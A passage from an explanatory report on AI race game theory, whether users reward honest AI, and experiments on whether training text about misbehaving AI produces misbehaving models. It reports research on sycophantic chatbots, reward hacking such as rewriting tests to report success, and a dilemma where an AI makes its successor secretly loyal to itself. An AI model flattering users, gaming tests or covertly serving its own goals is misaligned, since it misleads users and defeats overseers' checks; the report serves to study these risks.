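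If both labs are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 99% chance of keeping the prize if it wins. Each lab's average payoff is therefore 49.5, minus 0.01*D* for the risk of disaster. A lab that rushes against a careful rival wins and keeps the prize 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but the risk of disaster rises to 8.2% for both labs (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.01). The other two cases work the same way.

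| This lab / its rival | Average payoff to this lab | *D* = 200 | *D* = 800 | *D* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful / careful | 49.5 − 0.01*D* | 47.5 | 41.5 | 29.5 |
| Fast / careful | 72 − 0.082*D* | 55.6 | 6.4 | −92 |
| Careful / fast | 19.8 − 0.082*D* | 3.4 | −45.8 | −144.2 |
| Fast / fast | 45 − 0.1*D* | 25 | −35 | −155 |

Caution is the better choice against a careful rival when *D* exceeds 312.5 (49.5 − 0.01*D* > 72 − 0.082*D*). Against a fast rival, *D* must exceed 1,400 (19.8 − 0.082*D* > 45 − 0.1*D*).

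When *D* is below 312.5, each lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up worse off than if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At *D* = 200, each lab gets 25 when it could have had 47.5. A lab would gain 8.1 by breaking a promise to be careful while its rival kept it, so promises don't help. A binding rule would, and both labs would vote for one. A fine of more than 8.1 keeps a lab careful if its rival is careful, and a fine of more than 21.6 makes caution the better choice whatever its rival does.

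When *D* is between 312.5 and 1,400, the labs need trust more than a law. It is stable for both to be careful and also for both to rush, since in either case neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. The trust they need falls as *D* rises. At *D* = 400, a lab should be careful only if it is at least 74% sure that its rival will be. The threshold is 50% at 530 and 24% at 800. Inspections or a hotline might give labs that much confidence without any penalties. Above 1,400, a lab does better by being careful even if its rival rushes, so self-interest is enough.

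The speed advantage matters as much as the size of the disaster. If a fast lab won only 60% of races against a careful one, the thresholds would fall from 312.5 and 1,400 to about 83 and 150. If it won less than about 54%, caution would always be the better choice, even if a disaster did no harm beyond losing the prize. Huang's statement that the choice between speed and safety is a false one is in effect a claim about this win rate. The claim isn't absurd, since careless work can cause delays later, but most race models assume it is wrong.

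*D* is the loss to the lab, which may be far smaller than the external harm. The two thresholds are 3.125 and 14 times the value of winning. A lab can lose at most what the company is worth today, and the prize might be worth more than that. If only money counts, the labs are probably in the range where both rush. They leave that range only if the people who run them put a high value on their own lives or on everybody else's.

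Because only the ratio of *D*, the perceived cost of disaster, to the prize matters, a warning that raises both can fail to make labs more cautious. If *D* is 800 and the prize is 100, trust would be enough for the labs to be cautious. A warning that doubles *D* to 1,600 should make caution pay even without trust. But if the same warning also convinces the labs that the winner will gain more, they would need trust again once the prize rose by just over 14%, and both would rush if it went above 512. Telling people that a technology could take over the world plausibly raises both *D* and the perceived prize.

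### How many rivals, and how close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced what became the standard model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the AI first, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Cutting corners therefore brings a big advantage when *µ* is low. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

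Teams that know nobody's skill, including their own, settle on *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or on full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams means less safety because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, which happens a fifth of the time with five teams. Yet carelessness raises its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

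| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it has a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. But neither more information nor more teams always raises the risk. When enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, it can be safer for everyone's skill to be public than for each team to know only its own. Extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only unskilled teams cut corners and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

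A newer model with a different setup reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Mergers are among the policies that can help in some environments. These results conflict directly with Zuckerberg's hope that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. Fewer labs may well race less intensely, but the model covers only the danger of accidents, so it leaves out the danger of concentrating so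 much power in the labs that remain.

A lab's behaviour also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled when a state, rather than a company, will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is close to the leader, it gambles, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. So the most dangerous competitor may be one that is slightly behind and desperate. By that reasoning, export controls or secrecy could backfire if they keep a strong and hostile rival just short of the lead.

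They also found that safety research can lead competitors to take more risk. If competitors are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making that version safer gives them a reason to use it, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. The extra use can cancel some or all of the safety gain, and sometimes increases the overall risk. This complicates the case for pacing, which depends on developers spending the extra time making systems safer. It suggests that a limit on capabilities should not lapse as soon as safety methods improve a little.

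### Can an agreement hold without a law?

The two-lab game is played only once, but real labs can watch and respond to each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model written in reply to the pacing debate of September 2026. Two profit-seeking firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

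They find three ranges, much like those in the two-lab game. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective risk of racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing flat out regardless of the rival is not. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable. The gap between the thresholds is (1 − *g*)*β*, so the middle range, where firms need to trust each other, exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds and makes pacing easier.

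In the low-risk range, Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they wouldn't want a rule that bound them, unlike the labs in the two-lab game, which would both welcome one. The public might still want such a rule, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

In the middle range, one firm can't bring about mutual pacing by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down first. An agreement to pace can hold if both firms threaten to race forever once either cheats. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader would rather keep its lead than wait, so firms that wait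 too long to seek an agreement may not be able to reach one.

Hidden progress is the main weakness of these agreements. If a firm can develop a model in-house for months before anyone sees it, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, with risk not too high, pacing lasts only if the delay before rivals see progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by revealing progress before release.

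That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information about rivals makes things worse. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so a team that discovers a close rival can only respond by cutting corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish cheating later if they can see it. Telling labs how far their rivals have got is therefore probably useful once they have agreed to pace their development, but risky while they are still racing. Before any such agreement, evaluators should perhaps report to a government rather than to competitors.

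In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked through the same problem in words. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, all corresponding to something in the two-lab game: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large shared gain if everybody does, a small loss for a lab whose caution isn't returned, a small gain for a lab that exploits a cautious rival, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on research problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding labs that keep to safety standards.

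Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, though they badly want to be first, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them pay for much of the harm they cause. They acknowledge that the case for a dangerous AI race depends on first movers having a real advantage, and that in many markets later entrants do better. They add that if AI progress is very fast, the labs are in something closer to a one-shot game than a repeated one, which removes much of their incentive to behave well now for future benefit.

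*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares penalizing every unsafe developer with penalizing only those who broke a promise to develop safely. In its model, developers compete in pairs and copy successful strategies. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but may lose all their gains in a setback. With *s* = 1.5, developers as a group do best by taking the risk if the chance of a setback is below 33%. Above 78%, they choose safety without intervention. Between 33% and 78%, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe development spreads.

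Penalising everyone works in that middle zone but also suppresses useful risk-taking below 33%, and a regulator may not know which zone it is in. The voluntary scheme does not punish labs that never sign. Labs that sign act safely with each other, go fast against anyone who refuses to sign, and slow down anyone who signs and then cheats. The scheme gives the best result in nearly every zone, but when punishment hurts the punisher about as much as the cheat, some labs sign and cheat.

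Labs can choose whether to sign up to the scheme, but it binds them once they do. The White House accord has no penalties, so the model gives little reason to expect it to change behaviour. A more basic problem is that a setback in Han and colleagues' model hurts only the lab that took the risk, which is why they can describe a 30% chance of one as good for the group. If setbacks also hurt outsiders, the scheme's biggest flaw would be that labs are free not to sign.

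In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose an exchange rather than a penalty. The side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side has something to lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two sides.

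### How much time a common limit could buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the difference between racing and restraint. Its model covers a takeoff period that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to more capable models. In the baseline, they race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%.

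A lab that adopts the coordinated pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies the model to the White House accord and concludes that audits could lower the risk somewhat but wouldn't slow the race, since each lab would gain as much from speed as before. He also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without an agreement, because none could get ahead. This is an argument for openness, but real releases are late and incomplete. The model also treats only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it ignores what criminals or hostile states might do with published work.

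The restraint must be severe because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that slows down has more of it at each later stage. Halving research's share of computing power stretches 18 months to only 22. Gan's formula implies that stretching it to 69 months would require labs to cut that share from 50% to about 0.06%. This would nearly halt research in the early years, which is considerably more than most supporters of pacing have asked for.

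Gan describes these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan assumes that a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, a rate he chose to match another judgement in the same example. He also concludes that labs race so fast more because of the contest for first place than because they disregard shared risk. That conclusion depends partly on how he set the strength of the contest, which he chose so that racing labs would use exactly half their computing power for research. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share of the explanation falls from 65% to 44%. If that risk is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes labs race at the assumed speed.

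### People in simulated races

Labs are run by people, who may not behave like the players in a model. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing one other company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, and could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

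Neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions held. People took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and people more inclined to gamble didn't choose Unsafe more often. Participants chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, but it was a common choice even in the 90% group.

The main findings come from looking for patterns in the data after the experiment. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence is weaker still for the effect in the title, that people who are behind take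 more risks. They did so when both players had just chosen Safe, but that result only just reached significance. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

The experiment also left out the most important feature of the AI race, the risk of a disaster that would hit both sides. A player's recklessness could ruin only that player, and only after winning. The results show that people will take large private risks to win a small contest, and suggest that they copy each other. The experiment didn't test whether people would hold back if a disaster would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among its limitations and suggest testing coordinated slowdowns next.

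Researchers can't fill the gap by using AI models in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models followed extreme policies in the same game, while people varied more.

Wargames sacrifice control for realism. Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how the development of advanced AI might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws its evidence from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement led the interviews. Facilitators notice things that a two-button experiment leaves out, such as how negotiations break down or how a crisis changes people's minds. But the paper relies on three people's impressions rather than counts of what happened in the games. The game is also meant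 to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so they will probably conclude that AI is dangerous, whatever the truth about real labs.

### The numbers nobody has

The models largely share the same key quantities: how much speed a lab gains by cutting corners, how much danger that adds, how large the prize is compared with the labs' own losses, and how quickly rivals can see what a lab is doing. None of the models includes measurements of these quantities. The two-lab game can imply that a law, a hotline or nothing at all is needed, depending on the value of *D*, which nobody knows. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this uncertainty to its advantage by giving readers sliders to enter their own probability of doom.

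Some of the simplifications probably matter as much as the missing numbers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players who learn to make the technology safe at a fixed rate, and lists both assumptions as limitations. Frontier labs differ in wealth, skill and caution, and they decide how much safety research to do.

Real labs also disagree about the danger, whereas the labs in most of these models share one view of it. If one of the two labs believes that rushing is no riskier than being careful, it will rush whatever *D* is. The other lab, which still believes in the 10% risk, can no longer expect caution in return, so it will rush as well unless *D* is above 1,400. When *D* is between 312.5 and 1,400, trust therefore requires both labs to believe in the risk, and not everyone in the industry does.

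Researchers could estimate some of the inputs from the history of model releases, which might show how often the lab that tested less got to market first and how much business it won by doing so. The three ranges of the two-lab game depend most on the chance that a rushed model causes a catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate because no such catastrophe has happened.

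## Experiments and surveys: do users reward safer AI?

Race models mostly treat developers as the only players, but Zuckerberg's argument depends on customers. He predicts that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The words "with them" limit the claim considerably. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to write to a departing tenant and explain why she is keeping the deposit. An obedient agent writes the letter. An honest agent also tells the landlord that she will probably lose if the tenant goes to court. An agent that avoids harming other people refuses to invent damage to the apartment. The landlord wants obedience, and she may want honesty, at least after losing a case. But she has no selfish reason to pay for an agent that protects her tenant.

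To test whether users reward honesty, researchers have studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Some of these experiments also involve harm to other people.

### Do people prefer an AI that flatters them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approve of what their users do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the models in a preprint with the same title: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. The researchers gave them 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such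 as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The forum had judged the writers of all the selected Reddit posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. In many such disputes, someone other than the writer loses out, such as a relative or a flatmate.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. The median model gave 1,432 such answers about harmful acts, so the 47% endorsement rate covers only about a fifth of the statements. When the researchers included the vaguer answers, models still approved much more often than people did. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

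They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

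People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been than people who talked to the critical one, and 10% lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered group.

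In the live chats, people also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the harmful behaviour also brings users back.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that users reward honesty, but the study did not quite compare flattery with honesty. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was told to condemn people whatever they had done, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Most people would rather return to a chatbot that flatters them than one that always condemns them, so it is perhaps surprising that the critical one did only 9% worse. A tactful chatbot that sometimes agreed might have done better than both. In the imagined disputes, though,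 the critical reply matched what most people on the forum thought, and readers still preferred the flattering one by a similar margin or more. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, and saying that you would come back doesn't commit you to doing so.

More worryingly, the researchers also found that users couldn't tell when the chatbot was flattering them. People called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. Customers can't punish a chatbot for dishonesty if they mistake it for honesty. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed them just as much.

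### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger version of this experiment. On the 24th and 25th, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a score for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

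The new model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users liked it.

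The model then began praising almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive plans, and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says several journalists were preparing stories. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and started restoring an earlier version on the Monday, four days after the release began. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

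The withdrawal supports the market argument. OpenAI acted within days, without an order from a court or regulator, and promised that problems such as deception would block future launches even if user tests looked good. But the release counts against the argument, because customer approval persuaded OpenAI to overrule its testers. Users rewarded flattery with their private clicks but complained about it in public. OpenAI doesn't mention losing any customers, so embarrassment may have mattered more than sales.

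OpenAI also withdrew only the model whose flattery was blatant enough to embarrass it. Models that flattered more subtly, including its competitors' models, stayed on the market. Cheng and colleagues took the flattering replies for their imagined disputes from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released five months before the bad update, and that version had already sided with people whom the forum thought were in the wrong.

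### What a safer product is worth to its buyer

Someone who rates an honest chatbot highly might still refuse to pay more for it. Economists often measure willingness to pay with a choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and features. If people are equally likely to choose a $20 assistant and a $23 assistant that differs only in having passed a safety audit, the audit is worth about $3 to them. Cheng and colleagues didn't include prices in their study, and they studied individuals rather than companies. A company that buys AI for thousands of employees can run its own tests and must answer to its own customers, so it may be better at spotting flattery than someone who has just argued with a flatmate.

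A choice experiment would also have to distinguish between features that protect the buyer and features that protect everybody. A buyer has good reason to pay for privacy, which mostly protects her, but far less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, even if she takes the risk seriously. Suppose a careless developer has 500 million customers and a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that the risk falls in proportion to the customers it loses. Each customer who leaves reduces the risk by one in 50 billion. If she values her own life at $10 million, leaving is worth a fiftieth of a cent to her, and almost any inconvenience would outweigh that. Few people choose products as if they valued every stranger's life as highly as their own, though someone who did would leave at almost any price.

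A law that removed the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to the same customer, so it is consistent for her to keep using the product and want the government to restrict it.

### Worried people who keep using AI

American polls show similar results. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans choosing "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

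Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When given four options for the pace of development, 47% said companies should slow down, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

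How much worry a poll finds depends on the question, since someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they think is very unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters in May and June whether AI was likely to cause human extinction. 27% said it was, which is far below 73% but still high. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name it. Many people who say they are worried may therefore not act on it even as voters, let alone as customers.

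The summer's incidents don't seem to have changed many minds either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of Americans already thought so in February, before the incidents. Pew's question isn't identical to AP-NORC's, since Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. But Quinnipiac also found little change. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

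Americans' use of AI rose while their opinion of it worsened over much the same period. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who used it daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, the share expecting more harm than good from AI was up 11 points from a year earlier. In the same poll, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, according to TechSpot's *Americans using AI more but fear job losses*.

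Users don't seem to need much trust in the companies, either. Quinnipiac found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter use chatbots every day, while a majority think AI will put their personal information at risk. The privacy result is a problem for the market argument because a leak would hurt the users themselves. It also weakens Zuckerberg's inference that if billions of people use an agent, its makers must have solved alignment, since people will use a product they think may harm them if it is useful enough.

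However, rising use doesn't prove that customers ignore safety. The market argument requires people to switch to safer companies, not to give up AI, and these surveys don't show which companies gained or lost users. The people who are worried may also not be the ones using AI more, and some employees may use whatever their employer has bought. Still, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and that many were both. It also found more positive attitudes in Asia and Latin America, so a company that lost nervous Americans might be able to replace them with customers there.

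### Harm that is too rare to test

An experiment with 800 people can measure flattery, which is common, but it is far too small to study a dangerous failure that happens once in a million conversations. If 800 conversations pass without such a failure, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 270. With 500 million users each having one conversation a week, a rate just under that limit would mean almost two million failures a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

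A company as big as OpenAI can easily collect three million conversations, but it also has to recognise a failure in them. The GPT-4o test measured user satisfaction and found that users were pleased. Larger samples help even less with a catastrophe that harms everybody, because researchers can't let one happen to see which company customers prefer afterwards. They can ask people how they would react, but the answers would be guesses about an event nobody has experienced.

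## Experiments on whether writing about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether writing about treacherous AI helps to produce it. They trained near-identical models on different text and compared how the models behaved. The results support only a weak version of the claim.

### How text could become behaviour

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens of text. To predict well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters tend to behave, for example that detectives look for clues and that intelligent computers in many stories deceive their makers.

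When the developer then casts the model as an AI assistant, the model at first has little to draw on except the descriptions of AIs in its training text. Post-training uses example conversations and rewards to teach it how this assistant should behave. The old stories should hardly matter in situations that post-training covers well, but the model may fall back on them in other situations. For example, an email telling an AI that engineers will shut it down tonight resembles the opening of a story, so the model may respond as AIs usually do in the stories it was trained on.

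In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Turner asked researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models and then get a large lab to try the best ones, but also called the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

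### Documents about cheating

One of the earliest experiments came from Anthropic in 2025 and concerned reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might rewrite the program's test so that it always reports success. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of fake documents, one describing a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking without giving any examples of it.

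The largest model in the study hacked in 4.7% of the test tasks before reading either set of documents, 9.1% after reading the bad ones and 3.5% after reading the good ones. For a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. One of the other models didn't get worse after the bad documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why. As a side effect of the good documents, the largest model reasoned about its reward in 2.2% of answers, up from 0.5%. Some of those documents described doing what the user wants as the best way to earn reward.

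Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. Tampering with tests fell to roughly zero, and a slight increase in deceptive reasoning remained with only one of the training methods. Milder effects, such as tailoring answers to users' politics, sometimes persisted in weaker form. Hu and colleagues applied each method separately, and they expect commercial developers to remove more of these effects by combining the methods.

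After ordinary training in helpfulness, some models almost never sought reward. When the researchers then trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating, all of them cheated more, but those previously trained on the bad documents began seeking reward at a substantially higher rate. Text can therefore leave a tendency that ordinary tests miss and that later training brings out.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

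Anthropic's documents were concentrated and about one named model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether writing about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous, because they trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), tiny by commercial standards, and processed about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with evil machines from fiction such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic articles, papers and stories. One of these models got material in which AIs behaved badly, and the other got material in which they behaved well.

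The team then posed 4,174 two-option dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the dilemmas drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of bad choices before post-training.

| Training text | Dilemmas from articles | Dilemmas from textbooks |
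|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The 14-point gap between the first two rows is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed all kinds of writing about AI, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the harm comes from warnings and how much from films or marketing. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The 45% baseline may be partly due to a small model not understanding the question.

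The extra stories about AIs behaving badly had surprisingly little effect. The researchers wrote an average of 2,780 documents for each article dilemma, showing AIs taking the bad action. This raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points, and the rate did not change on dilemmas the documents didn't cover. Stories about AIs behaving well had a far larger effect, which also carried over to the textbook dilemmas.

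After identical post-training, the model trained with extra stories about AI behaving badly made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to find and correct. The benefit of stories about AI behaving well lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with those stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

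However, when the researchers added stories about dangerous AI only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training. An earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material unrelated to safety moved models back towards the rates of misalignment they had before post-training. A company that adapts a finished model for its own use might therefore undo some of the correction without noticing.

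Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because each run used about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips. They also didn't use the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that leading labs now rely on. Their models were too weak to act as agents, so they could answer questions about which action an AI would take but couldn't carry it out.

### Larger models and conflicting lessons

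OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini and got mostly negative results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the experiment, which was run by a team that included Korbak and Balesni before the company fired them. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three copies then received reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

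On multiple-choice dilemmas like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects on most tests, and the copies trained on them did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The copy trained on the bad documents did best on one test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents, with chances to falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores didn't differ significantly. The team suspects that training on documents about AI misbehavior, whatever the AI in them ends up doing, makes the issue more prominent to the model and so helps later training. They tested only one kind of document in one amount, so other mixtures might work better or worse.

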